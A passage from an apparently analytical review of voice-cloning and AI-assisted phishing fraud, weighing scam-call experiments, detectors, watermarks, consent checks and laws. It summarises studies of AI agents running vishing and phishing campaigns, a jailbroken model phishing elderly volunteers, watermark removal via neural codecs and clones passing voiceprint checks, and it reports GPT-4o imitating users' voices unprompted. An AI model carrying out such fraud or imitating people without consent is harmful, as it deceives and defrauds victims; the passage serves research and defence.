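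People entered digits on 148 of the phones called, or 4.9%. Most calls reached only voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message must have been much higher. Of the 256 people who pressed 1, 58% went on to enter digits.

Afterwards, 35 people said the scam had convinced them and 37 said it had not. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people often comply with scam calls despite their suspicions. They probably do, but these answers are weak evidence of it. People answered moments after learning that they had fallen for a fake, when they may have been embarrassed to admit they had believed it. A few also said they had typed false digits. For both reasons, we can't tell from the answers how many people gave their real number to a caller they suspected.

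To be cautious, Tu and colleagues subtracted everyone who said they were unconvinced and called the rest "possibly tricked". They compared ten groups of 300 phones:

| What differed | Possibly tricked |
|---|---|
| University pay office or IRS | 39 of 600 against 3 of 600 |
| Toll-free number or Washington number | 12 of 300 against 2 of 300 |
| Caller's name on the screen or number only | 31 of 300 against 21 of 300 |
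| Recorded human voice or synthetic voice | 6 of 300 against 2 of 300 |
| American accent or Indian accent | 6 of 300 against 3 of 300 |
| Threat or reward | 23 of 600 against 19 of 600 |

After correction for multiple tests, only the caller's claimed identity and the toll-free number had a conclusive or nearly conclusive effect. The paper's abstract is a little misleading in crediting "spoofed Caller ID", because showing a caller's name had no significant effect.

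The comparison between the pay office and the IRS is also flawed, because the pay-office calls came from a local number and the IRS calls from a Washington one. But when another group heard the IRS threat from a local number, only 2% were possibly tricked, compared with 6.5% for the pay office, so most of the gap remains. Some of it may come from publicity, since many people who doubted the IRS calls said they knew the IRS doesn't phone like that.

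The experiment is weak evidence that a human voice tricks more people than a synthetic one. The human voice tricked six people and the synthetic voice tricked two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team would have needed nearly 1,200 phones in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably. The calls do show that a synthetic voice of 2017 quality, resembling nobody in particular, could get digits from 10% of the phones in a group when it mentioned the staff's next pay.

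LUMS's *Training Users to Recognize Persuasion Techniques in Vishing Calls* describes a staged vishing (telephone phishing) call to students in Lahore who had practised spotting such calls with a chatbot. Most said the call was believable because of the landline number, the actors' story and the unlikelihood of a scam involving their university. *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers* tested 27 scripts with different pretexts and requests on 186 people. Many complied even though they had received a warning.

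### A caller with the listener's accent

The Arizona calls hint that a scammer's accent may matter little once someone is on the line, although the target's own accent should work better if people trust those who resemble them. Eight people entered digits for the American voice and nine for the Indian one. The American voice has the higher count of people possibly tricked only because more of those who heard the Indian voice said afterwards that they were unconvinced. (Five of the nine did, so the published figure of three possibly tricked appears to be an error for four.) These numbers are tiny, but the Indian accent apparently didn't make people less inclined to press the keys, even though it made them more inclined to voice doubts.

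In *Exploring the Impact of Ethnicity on Susceptibility to Voice Phishing*, Ray, Saha and colleagues (2023) directly tested the effect of matching a voice's accent to the listener's first language. They recruited 140 people, 35 each with English, Hindi, Spanish or Chinese as a first language. Each participant heard two synthetic messages in English asking for credit card details, one about a parcel and one about a new Medicare card. For participants whose first language wasn't English, one message had the accent of their first language and the other had a standard American accent. Participants then said how likely they were to give the details.

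Spanish speakers were 23.7% more susceptible to the American voice than to the Spanish-accented one, and Chinese speakers were 8.7% more susceptible to the American voice than to the Chinese-accented one. Only Hindi speakers were more susceptible to their own accent. Bhatti and colleagues cite this study as showing that a match in accent and ethnicity shapes susceptibility. It does, but the match seems to have lowered susceptibility in two of the three groups.

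Neither result is strong. The team used a correlation designed for ordered answers, such as "likely" and "very likely", on languages and accents, which have no order. Nearly all the published coefficients are 0.99, which is hard to interpret. The Medicare story also fit the participants poorly, because Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over and no participant was over 62.

The most likely explanation is that listeners care whether a voice suits the organisation the caller claims to represent. Most people would expect a caller from Medicare to have an American accent. This didn't complicate earlier experiments, in which people trusted machines with an accent like their own, because those machines weren't impersonating anyone.

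### A cloned sister whom nobody knew

People might also recognise an AI caller because it sounds artificial. Bhatti and colleagues had 22 Americans listen to 16 openings of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Two men and two synthetic voices had delivered the same four scripts, once calmly and once urgently. The listeners labelled each clip as human, AI or unsure, and were right 37.5% of the time.

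The paper calls this score below chance, but it counts every "unsure" as a mistake. If listeners were unsure about a quarter of the clips and guessed at the rest, they would score exactly 37.5%. That fits the team's estimate of sensitivity, which was close to zero. So the listeners couldn't tell the voices apart, but they did no worse than guessing. More importantly, nobody asked them whether they would have handed over their details, and none of the voices was a clone.

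For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave each of 4,100 American participants one scam call to hear or a transcript to read, and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Overall, 16.5% said yes or were unsure. The most successful call used a voice cloned with ElevenLabs to imitate a sister in distress, and 36.1% of the people who heard it said they would or might comply.

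This experiment does not fill the gap in research on cloned relatives, because participants heard shared recordings rather than their own sisters' voices. Even if the voice was a perfect copy, they had no memory of the original to compare it with, so they were responding to a stranger's story about a sister.

*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the team's own summary, reports that 32.6% of listeners would or might have complied when a real person asked for a donation to charity. The study had 37 conditions, or about 110 people in each if the groups were equal. At that size, the 3.5-point gap between this request and the cloned sister's call has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The study therefore does not show that a cloned sister persuaded more listeners than a stranger with a good cause. The summary reports no version of the sister's call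 in an ordinary voice.

It also reports that the odds of compliance with the sister's call were 5.33 times those for a scam about a MasterCard account. That implies a compliance rate of just under 10% for the card scam, so the rate for the sister's call was nearly four times as high.

Listeners' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than their ratings of trustworthiness or humanness did. This is some evidence that the pitch matters more than sounding human. But asking people whether a call is persuasive is close to asking whether they would comply, and the same people answered both questions about a hypothetical choice. Someone who calmly answers "unsure" in a study might hang up on a real caller, or might panic and pay.

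Tu and colleagues describe an older experiment by Aburrous and colleagues that comes closest to testing imitation of a voice the target knows. Female colleagues phoned 50 employees and tried to get their usernames and passwords for online banking, and 32% handed them over. The callers used their own voices, so the result gives a rough idea of what a flawless clone of a colleague's voice could achieve in that workplace. No strangers made the same request, so the experiment can't show how much the familiar voice contributed.

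### Phishing in writing

The effect of a sender's identity is easier to isolate in phishing emails, and an early experiment suggests that a friend's name strongly influences compliance. In that experiment, which Tu and colleagues also describe, Jagatic and colleagues (2007) used information from social networks to send students emails that seemed to come from friends. Of the students they targeted, 72% entered their login details on the website they were sent to.

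Researchers turned their attention to personal facts because language models can collect and use them cheaply. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested on real recipients whether a model could run a targeted email campaign by itself, from gathering information to writing and delivering the emails, and concluded that it could. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), also examines the economics of these campaigns. The study tested how well a model could write emails using facts about the recipients, not whether it could write like someone they knew.

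A trial with older adults used even less imitation. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. The volunteers knew only that they had joined a study about emails. Twelve of them, or 11%, clicked a link. With so few people, the true rate could be between about 6% and 18%.

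One of the emails offered free coffee at a charity event, and its only personal detail was a first name. Heiding and Lermen describe the people who clicked as "compromised", which is a strong word for people who only opened a web page, though a real attacker's page could go on to ask for a password. The trial had no emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made the scam more effective. The differences in results between the AI models also mean little, because the emails came from different templates.

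*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) treats personal detail more carefully than any other 2026 experiment. The researchers asked 180 working Americans for facts about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each person. The simplest emails mentioned only the workplace. The next level added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the highest added a coworker and a shared project. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

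Each extra level of personal detail raised the rating by 2.4 points and the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%. Over the three steps from the simplest emails to the most detailed, the rating rose by about 7 points and the odds were multiplied by about 2.1 (1.28³). If, for illustration, 20% of people had chosen to open the link in the simplest emails, about 34% would have done so in the most detailed ones. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have thought the personal details hardly mattered.

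Details could also backfire. Participants became suspicious when a fact was wrong or vague, or when a request came through a channel their workplace wouldn't use for it. People who chose not to open the link were less likely to report a more detailed email and more likely to delete it, which puts colleagues who might get the same email at risk.

Emails from a named person who mentioned a real coworker did better than emails from a department. However, GPT-4o chose the sender, tone and method of persuasion, so other differences between the emails may explain this result. A line such as "Taylor mentioned the migration project" also uses Taylor's name without imitating how Taylor writes.

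Other experiments compare complete emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate how suspicious they found either AI emails built from public social media posts or real phishing emails from an industry collection. For ethical reasons, the study did not test the emails on the people they targeted. Francia and colleagues also describe a field trial by Czybik and colleagues that counted clicks among about 7,700 recipients of AI emails based on web searches.

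The largest reported advantage for AI comes from a staged romance scam. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that chatbots got people to install a suspicious app 46% of the time, compared with 18% for human scammers. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) covers what appears to be the same trial and adds that participants also trusted the chatbot more. But a romance scammer poses as a new acquaintance, so the chatbot wasn't imitating anyone the participants knew. It may have done better because it was more attentive, more patient, or a better writer.

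None of these trials kept the facts fixed and varied only whether the message sounded like a particular friend or colleague. The work on persona clones shows that some people who know the author can't reliably pick out a good imitation, but these phishing trials don't show whether those people would send money in response to one.

### What automated callers cost

Automation could make fraud worse even if imitation didn't make each call more effective. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) describes tests in which voice agents carried out scams from start to finish, with researchers playing gullible victims. The tests show what the software can do and what it costs, but not whether real people would be deceived. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) reports conversations between an agent and real participants. Participants disclosed less information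 when the researchers told them more explicitly to protect it, but some still disclosed it after the most explicit instructions.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller paid US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems they tested would make a profit of about $1 to $3 an hour. (Their summary is muddled about whether Gemini is one of the three, but the payback time it gives for Gemini implies a profit.) Developing such a system would cost roughly $16,000, and the most profitable one would need 226 days of non-stop calling to recover that cost.

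Those 226 days seem to assume one call at a time. Software running a hundred calls in parallel would cut the period to little more than two days, provided that the scammers could find enough people to call. However, few scam operations pay US wages. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists who documented people abducted and forced to run scams in Southeast Asia, and AI saves much less money when compared with forced labour. All of these estimates depend on how many people who say "yes" or "unsure" in a survey would actually pay.

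Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger today is cheap automation rather than unusual persuasiveness, and their data support this. For example, a machine that convinces half as many people per call as a human but makes ten times as many calls would deceive five times as many people.

### Which experiments isolate likeness

A successful scam call usually combines a familiar voice with private facts, an authority and a deadline, so a high success rate can't be credited to any one of them. The experiments separate these causes unevenly:

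| Possible cause | Best test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice like the listener's own | Trust game with own-voice clones | More people took the risk |
| Accent like the listener's own | Ray and colleagues | Worse for two groups, better for one |
| Voice of someone the listener knows | None of these trials | Unknown |
| Writing style of someone the reader knows | None of these trials | Unknown |
| Personal facts | Francia and colleagues | Odds of a stated click up 28% per level |
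| Authority | Tu and colleagues | A familiar employer beat the tax authority |
| Urgency | None that measured compliance | Unknown |

The lack of experiments isolating urgency's effect on compliance is surprising, since nearly every account of fraud stresses urgency. Tu and colleagues compared threats with rewards, but all their messages began with a statement that they were urgent. Bhatti and colleagues varied urgency, but only to test whether it affected people's guesses about AI. In the study by Ray and colleagues, most of the people who said they would share their card details also said the message's urgency had influenced them. This suggests that urgency matters, but confirming it would require a comparison with a calm version of the same call.

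Authority is also hard to separate from personal relevance. An employee may obey the pay office because it has power over them or because they want to be paid.

The trust game is therefore the only experiment here that randomly varied a voice's likeness and measured what people did with money. But the likeness was to the listener's own voice and only $1.25 was at stake, so it is poor evidence of how a parent would respond to a clone of their daughter's voice. The scam experiments show that a fraudster can succeed without a familiar voice, but not whether having one would help. A parent who ignores a stranger's story might still act on the same story in their child's voice.

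The direct test is probably missing for ethical reasons. The university's personnel department refused to let Tu and colleagues use its name, and complaints about their recorded messages paused the study for about 12 hours while an ethics board reviewed it. A call that imitated a participant's own sister begging for help would be far harder to approve.

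## Protections: verification, detection, disclosure and limits on cloning tools

People can guard against voice-cloning fraud without knowing how much the cloned voice contributes to its success. The fraudster has to make the clone, reach the victim, stop the victim from checking the story and collect the money. Cloning companies can make the first step harder, and software can give a warning during the call. The victim can also check the story before paying, which takes very little effort and works equally well however good the clone is.

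### Calling back

In a leaflet on family-emergency scams, the FTC (2023), the US consumer-protection agency, advises people to look up the relative's number themselves and ask another family member about the story. Huffman recommends that people check any unexpected request for money or a security code through a number or app they already trust.

Cloning a daughter's voice doesn't give a fraudster her phone, so her mother can check even a convincing call by dialing her daughter's usual number. Deborah Del Mastro called her daughter only after she had paid, and calling earlier would probably have exposed the fraud.

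The number shown on an incoming call does not reliably identify the caller, because callers can fake it. Some phone networks now sign calls to vouch for the number, but *BVI* (2026) points out that a signature does not show which organisation is calling. Australia requires phone companies to mark texts from unregistered sender names as "Unverified", but voice calls have no equivalent.

Calling back can also establish who was speaking when careful listening can't. A parent might be willing to pay despite strong doubts that the voice is their daughter's, but if they call her and she answers from her office, they no longer have to guess.

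The check fails if the victim never makes the call, and CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) lists secrecy and quick payment among callers' usual demands. The daughter may also be asleep or in a meeting, and an unanswered call could make the kidnapping seem more real, so it makes sense to try another relative as well. A fraudster could answer in the daughter's voice, but would first have to commit a separate crime by taking over her number.

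Companies can make the same check. At Fideuram, Paolo Molesini could have verified the request by calling the law firm or Carlo Messina on a number he already had.

### Safe words

The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, describes a safe word as a code word or phrase that a family or team agrees on in advance and keeps secret. Kimberly Hyun, the marketing researcher, recommended one to Arshad. It works because cloning someone's voice doesn't reveal the word.

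A persona clone is more dangerous here because, if the family agreed on the word in a text message, a system that searches the daughter's message archive could find it. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises people never to share the word online, to avoid birthdays and pets' names, and to practise using it. It also suggests asking personal questions, but these are weaker because a fraudster can research the answers.

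The caller has to be the one who says the word, because a fraudster could reverse the test by asking, "What's our word, so I know it's you?", and a frightened grandparent might answer.

Safe words work better against some frauds than others. A real grandchild calling about a car accident should be able to give the word, so an excuse for not giving it is a strong warning. In a staged kidnapping, the parent may hear only a few seconds of sobbing before a stranger takes over the call. A real hostage might not be able to give the word either, so its absence proves little, and calling the child directly is a better check.

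### A second person's approval

Companies can require two people to approve a large payment, so that deceiving one employee isn't enough. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations can no longer accept a familiar voice or face without some further check.

The second approver has to check the request independently. Suppose a fraud would fool each of two approvers 10% of the time. If they check separately, it fools both only 1% of the time, but if the second relies on the first one's word, the rate stays at 10%. At Fideuram, several people may have handled the payments without anyone else checking the request. A rule that any two colleagues must agree would be little help if both had joined a fake video call like the one at Arup.

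### Whether people check under pressure

There is little evidence that people use these checks during a real call. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and partially sighted people in the United States, describes a family that adopted code words after a neighbour lost $15,000 to a fake emergency call. This shows that families do set up safe words, but not that anyone remembers to ask for one in a panic. ScamVerify, a company that sells scam protection, calls a family safe word the most effective defence against voice-cloning scams. That may be true when people use one, but its value also depends on how many people do.

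People often know about a scam and still take risks. *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* reports a survey of 1,696 US adults by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. 82% recognised a demand for gift cards in an urgent financial matter as a scam tactic, but 21% said they answered calls from unknown numbers at least half the time, and 65% didn't use distinctly different passwords for every account. The article gives no figures for safe words or call-backs. Knowing the advice is probably not enough, since many people in the staged scam calls described earlier complied even after a warning.

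### How detectors work, and where they fail

A deepfake detector is usually a neural network trained on examples of real and synthetic speech. It gives each clip a score and flags the clip if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips. Researchers therefore often report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake clips missed equals the share of real clips wrongly flagged. A detector that guesses at random has an equal error rate of 50%.

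A detector can do extremely well on speech from the cloning systems it was trained on and badly on speech from others. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained a detector on Mandarin speech from three cloning systems. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers cloned with those systems, but 24.84% on clips from eight newer ones. The second test had only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the increase is far too large to be chance. The team concluded that the detector had mostly learned the flaws of particular systems, and that some newer systems had more natural rhythm and breathing.

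Telephone calls also make detection harder, because a traditional line carries only a narrow range of frequencies and compression discards fine detail that a detector may need. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) built a simple detector from 36 measurements of pitch, loudness and other properties, and tested it on speech that had passed through telephone and internet codecs, which compress audio for transmission.

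In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) played real and synthetic speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded the received audio. The recordings include the effects of noise suppression, echo cancellation and data loss on a real connection, which laboratory simulations often leave out.

| Detector | Error in easier test | Error in harder test | What changed |
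|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 0.8% | 24.8% | Eight unfamiliar speech systems |
| Hong and colleagues | 0.8% | 16.2% | Background noise |
| Xue and colleagues | 5.4% | 13.8% | Seven call and messaging services |
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, 36 measurements | 9.5% | 23.5% | Codecs and unfamiliar speech systems |
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, 4 measurements | 17.0% | 22.9% | Codecs and unfamiliar speech systems |

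The detector in the last row uses only measurements of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. Its error rises little on the harder test, as Sukhdeve and colleagues emphasise, but mainly because it was higher to begin with. The two versions performed almost equally poorly on that test. An advantage of the smaller version is that an expert could explain to a court what it measured.

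Training can remove much of the error that noise and transmission cause. Hong and colleagues reduced the error on noisy audio to 2.6% by adding realistic noise to the training clips. Xue and colleagues trained a detector on matching clips from before and after transmission, which reduced its average error on the seven services to 6.8%.

Preparing detectors for unfamiliar speech is harder. When Xue and colleagues trained detectors on eight public collections, the error on their own recordings ranged from 34% to 50%. It was nearly as high on clips that had never passed through a call, so transmission wasn't the main cause. Hong and colleagues' detector also had an error of only 3.5% on the older test set that Sukhdeve and colleagues used, which includes audio processed by codecs, so a good detector can apparently handle telephone audio when the fakes are older.

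Calling services can use neural codecs to compress real speech, and speech generators use them to produce fakes, which makes the two harder for detectors to tell apart. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that this compression sharply reduced accuracy, especially for detectors that had learned to treat codec traces as signs of a fake. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that two codecs at low data rates mainly made real speech look fake, while a third made fakes harder to detect.

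A detector also has to work quickly to protect someone during a call. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most systems analyse a complete recording, and *SENTRY* (2026) says that the strongest ones need powerful processors that cheap network equipment lacks. Vendors' rankings don't yet show how well their products handle calls. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one such product, describes a benchmark with two telephone versions of its 4,524 clips, but no results for either version had appeared by November 2026.

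### Why most alarms would be false

Like suspicious human listeners, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if clones are rare. Let b be the share of calls that use a clone, s the share of clones that the detector catches, and f the share of real calls that it wrongly flags. The share of its alarms that are true is:

b × s / [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 uses a clone and the detector is right 94.5% of the time on cloned and real calls alike. In 100,000 calls, it would catch about 94 of the 100 clones but also flag about 5,495 of the 99,900 real calls, so only 1.7% of its alarms would be correct.

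Both inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often callers use clones, and the 94.5% accuracy figure comes from clips that were not phone calls. It is the average for a detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their online game. The detector's accuracy fell to about 84% on fakes from speech systems built like language models, and to 85% on those from diffusion models, another recent design.

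Catching more clones would hardly make the alarms more reliable. If a detector caught every clone but still flagged 5.5% of real calls, only 1.8% of its alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 1,000 real calls. People who receive dozens of false warnings will probably start to ignore them, and a false warning about a call from a relative in real trouble could do serious harm.

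A detector is more useful on calls that are already suspicious. If a bank ran it only on callers asking for a large transfer to a new account, and 1 in 10 of them used a clone, about 66% of the alarms would be true at the same accuracy. The bank could respond to an alarm by calling the customer back. It shouldn't approve a transfer just because no alarm went off, since a clone from an unfamiliar system may well go undetected.

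### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in synthetic speech that software can find later. In a common design, one network adds the pattern and another reads it. During training, developers distort the audio between the two, so the networks learn to make a pattern that survives noise, filtering and compression while staying too faint to hear. Detectors look for accidental flaws, which disappear as speech systems improve. A watermark is added deliberately, so it can remain even in speech without those flaws.

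Existing watermarks survive ordinary processing fairly well but often disappear when someone passes the audio through a neural codec. The codec rebuilds the waveform and can discard the watermark while keeping the voice. *NeuMark* (2026) found this weakness in AudioSeal and similar methods, and *DuraMark* (2026) also reports sharp drops in performance. The codecs are freely available, so a fraudster needs no special skill to remove a watermark this way.

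Newer designs do better. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that training with two efficient neural codecs also protected the mark against codecs not used in training. *DuraMark* describes a mark hidden in the lengths of speech sounds. Software still detected it over 95% of the time after all the attacks tested, but these didn't include changes of speed, which were difficult for every method in *NeuMark* and seem an obvious threat to a mark that depends on timing.

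However well a watermark is engineered, fraudsters can leave it out by using an openly available cloning system. Human speech has no watermark either. A watermark is therefore good evidence that a voice is synthetic, but its absence is almost no evidence either way. To protect someone during a call, their phone or network would also have to check for the watermark.

### Voiceprints as passwords

Some banks and other services identify callers by voice. The customer records a sample, the system stores its speaker embedding, and on later calls it accepts anyone whose embedding is similar enough. This can stop a stranger who speaks in their own voice, but a voice clone is designed to produce an embedding similar to the customer's.

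Hong and colleagues tested a speaker verification model with a threshold strict enough to accept only 1 impostor in 10,000. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free systems, and the model accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones, depending on the system. The model had learned to distinguish one speaker from another, which doesn't require detecting synthetic speech.

The paper describes this as an attack on commercial verification, but the team trained the model themselves, so the percentages may not apply to any particular bank. They also used 20 minutes of speech per person, far more than a voicemail greeting provides. Even so, a check that accepted a tenth as many clones would protect a savings account poorly, particularly if a fraudster could call several times.

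A voiceprint is also a weak password because people reveal their voices whenever they speak and can't choose new ones after a theft. A bank could add a deepfake detector, but this only helps if the detector recognises speech from the latest cloning systems. Hong and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese online bank WeBank, recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as a voice and a registered device. They don't report what WeBank or other banks have changed.

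Dropping telephone checks would also hurt people. Several of the blind and partially sighted participants in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* relied on the telephone to deal with the US Social Security Administration because camera-based checks were inaccessible to them. A bank that replaces voice recognition with a selfie would shut out some blind and partially sighted customers. A code sent to a registered device or a call back to a registered number may suit them better.

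### Consent checks by cloning companies

Voice-cloning companies can stop a fraud before anyone makes a call by checking that the speaker has agreed to be cloned. The product-testing organisation Consumer Reports assessed six of these companies in March 2025. Its assessment, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four took no basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission.

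Arshad reports that the four companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only required users to tick a box saying they had the legal right to clone the voice. This may let a company blame the user later, but it doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie.

The other two companies had real checks, but they differed in strength. NBC Miami reports that Resemble AI required users to record the voice live, but the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a recording of a particular consent statement. A fraudster is unlikely to find a clip of the victim reading that statement but could produce one with another company's cloning tool, so each company's check depends partly on how careful its competitors are.

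These results are from early 2025, and the companies may have changed their checks since. Consumer Reports also wants them to collect identifying information from customers who create clones. That could help the police trace whoever made a clone, though it wouldn't prevent one from being made.

Stricter checks make cloning tools harder for honest users to use. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) lists audio editing, film dubbing and narration among the legitimate uses of cloning. An actor can easily read out a consent statement, but someone who has already lost their speech can't, so a company would need another way to confirm that an old recording is of that person's voice.

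No company can enforce its checks on software that people run themselves. GPT-SoVITS, one of the systems that Hong and colleagues used, is free and can learn a voice in about ten minutes from a minute or two of speech. Consent checks at commercial services can still deter people with little technical skill, but an organised gang can avoid them.

### Laws on labelling

Some laws require people to disclose synthetic speech, and others require the imitated person's permission to make or use it. A company could meet either requirement without meeting the other, for example by labeling a cloned voice as synthetic but not asking that person's permission.

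The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with labelling. Under Article 50, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Providers of generative systems must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them. These duties began on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, an extension that has now expired. According to Net Influencer, the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes had no extension.

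FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That should influence a company that sells a voice assistant or cloning service in Europe, but it will hardly influence a gang that is already committing fraud. The marking duty is also limited by the watermarks themselves, which a fraudster may be able to remove.

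Disclosure may not do much about honest persuasion either, since it had no detectable effect on trust in own-voice clones in the trust game. It still gives people information they may want for other reasons and lets a customer ask for a human.

### Laws on consent

In the United States, the main federal rule on AI telephone calls concerns the recipient's consent. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law on automated calls. According to ScamVerify, this makes AI-voice robocalls illegal without the recipient's prior express consent, and recipients can sue for $500 to $1,500 per call. A company with this consent could still be using the voice of someone who never agreed to it.

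The ruling gives regulators and phone companies a clear basis for acting against mass calling. The same year, the FCC proposed a $6 million fine against a political consultant over deepfake robocalls. But fraudsters often call from abroad, and the right to sue is little use to a victim if nobody can find the caller. ScamVerify also notes that automatic screening has trouble telling AI voices from real ones.

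Rights over one's voice protect the person whom the clone imitates. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a US appeals court held that Bette Midler could sue over a car advertisement because, after she refused to take part, another singer had deliberately imitated her voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects everyone's voice, real or simulated, against unauthorised commercial use. The European amendment that postponed the marking deadline also banned AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, but the ban doesn't cover ordinary voice clones.

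These rights work best against identifiable defendants, such as advertisers and record companies. If a scammer clones a daughter's voice to demand a false ransom from her mother, the mother loses the money but the daughter holds the rights to the voice, and neither can sue a caller they can't identify.

Companies that provide cloning tools are easier to find than the people who misuse them. Consumer Reports argues that products with few safeguards may already break US consumer-protection law, and Brookman asked Congress for clearer rules on when such companies are responsible for misuse. The ELVIS Act covers tools whose primary purpose is to copy people without authorisation, but a general cloning service could argue that its tool is mainly for narration and dubbing.

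## How to evaluate the risk of imitation

A regulator deciding which cloning tools to restrict would want to know how much a cloned voice helps a fraud succeed. Developers and researchers publish many figures about imitation, but most describe the audio rather than what people do after hearing it.

### What the usual measures miss

Speaker-similarity scores are the cheapest measure because software calculates them without listeners. Developers usually choose the encoder with the lowest error rate at telling speakers apart, and assume that its scores reflect what people hear. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*. They trained encoders in 35 ways and compared the scores with listeners' ratings of how alike different speakers sounded. An encoder's error rate had almost no relationship with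 how well its scores matched the ratings (correlation 0.07).

The encoders that agreed least with listeners' ratings of likeness spread speakers out along many independent directions, while people seem to judge likeness along only a few. Cutting one encoder's embeddings from 192 numbers to three raised its correlation with the ratings from 0.08 to 0.74, but also raised its error rate at telling speakers apart from under 2% to at least 13%.

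Changing the encoder can reverse a result. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) used three encoders to measure how closely one system's clones matched the original speakers. Clones of queer and transgender speakers scored significantly closer than clones of other speakers with one encoder, significantly less close with another, and not significantly different with the third. In *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) compared 43 speech models with human ratings and found only partial agreement, which varied widely between models. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), automatic measures also tend to miss rhythm, emotion and emphasis.

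Listeners rate naturalness, typically by scoring a clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). *TTSDS2* (2025) notes that side-by-side comparisons work better when these scores cluster near the top. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) objects that "naturalness" is poorly defined, because it depends on the context and the listener, and that researchers commonly test isolated sentences with no particular use in mind. A few seconds of sobbing on a bad phone line might score poorly for naturalness and still convince a parent that they are hearing their child.

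| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-similarity score | Whether software places two voices close together | Whether people agree |
| Naturalness rating | Whether speech sounds human or well made | Whose voice it sounds like |
| Identity judgment | Whether listeners accept a clone as the same speaker | Whether they would act on it |
| Trust rating | What listeners think of the speaker | What they would risk |
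| Money risked | Whether people act when it could cost them a little | Fear, urgency and large sums |
| Compliance | Whether people do what the caller asks | Why they do it |

Even measures of behaviour must be compared carefully. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, better audio strengthened the effect of own-voice clones, so a newer system might do better in the same trust game because its clones are closer copies or just because its audio is clearer.

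None of these measures shows how often a system imitates someone when nobody has asked it to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes *efficacy*, how far a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, from *propensity*, how often it tries to manipulate them. A voice system's skill at imitation likewise doesn't determine how often it imitates people without permission, so even a poor imitator could slip into other people's voices.

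### A model that copied its user

GPT-4o used a single neural network to take in and produce speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that during testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked.

The card doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that the model took its own voice from a sample in its instructions, so the user's speech gave it a second voice to continue from. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of two other systems, SALM-Duplex and Moshi, carries information that identifies the user's voice. A model needs such information to imitate a user, but its presence doesn't mean that these systems would imitate anyone.

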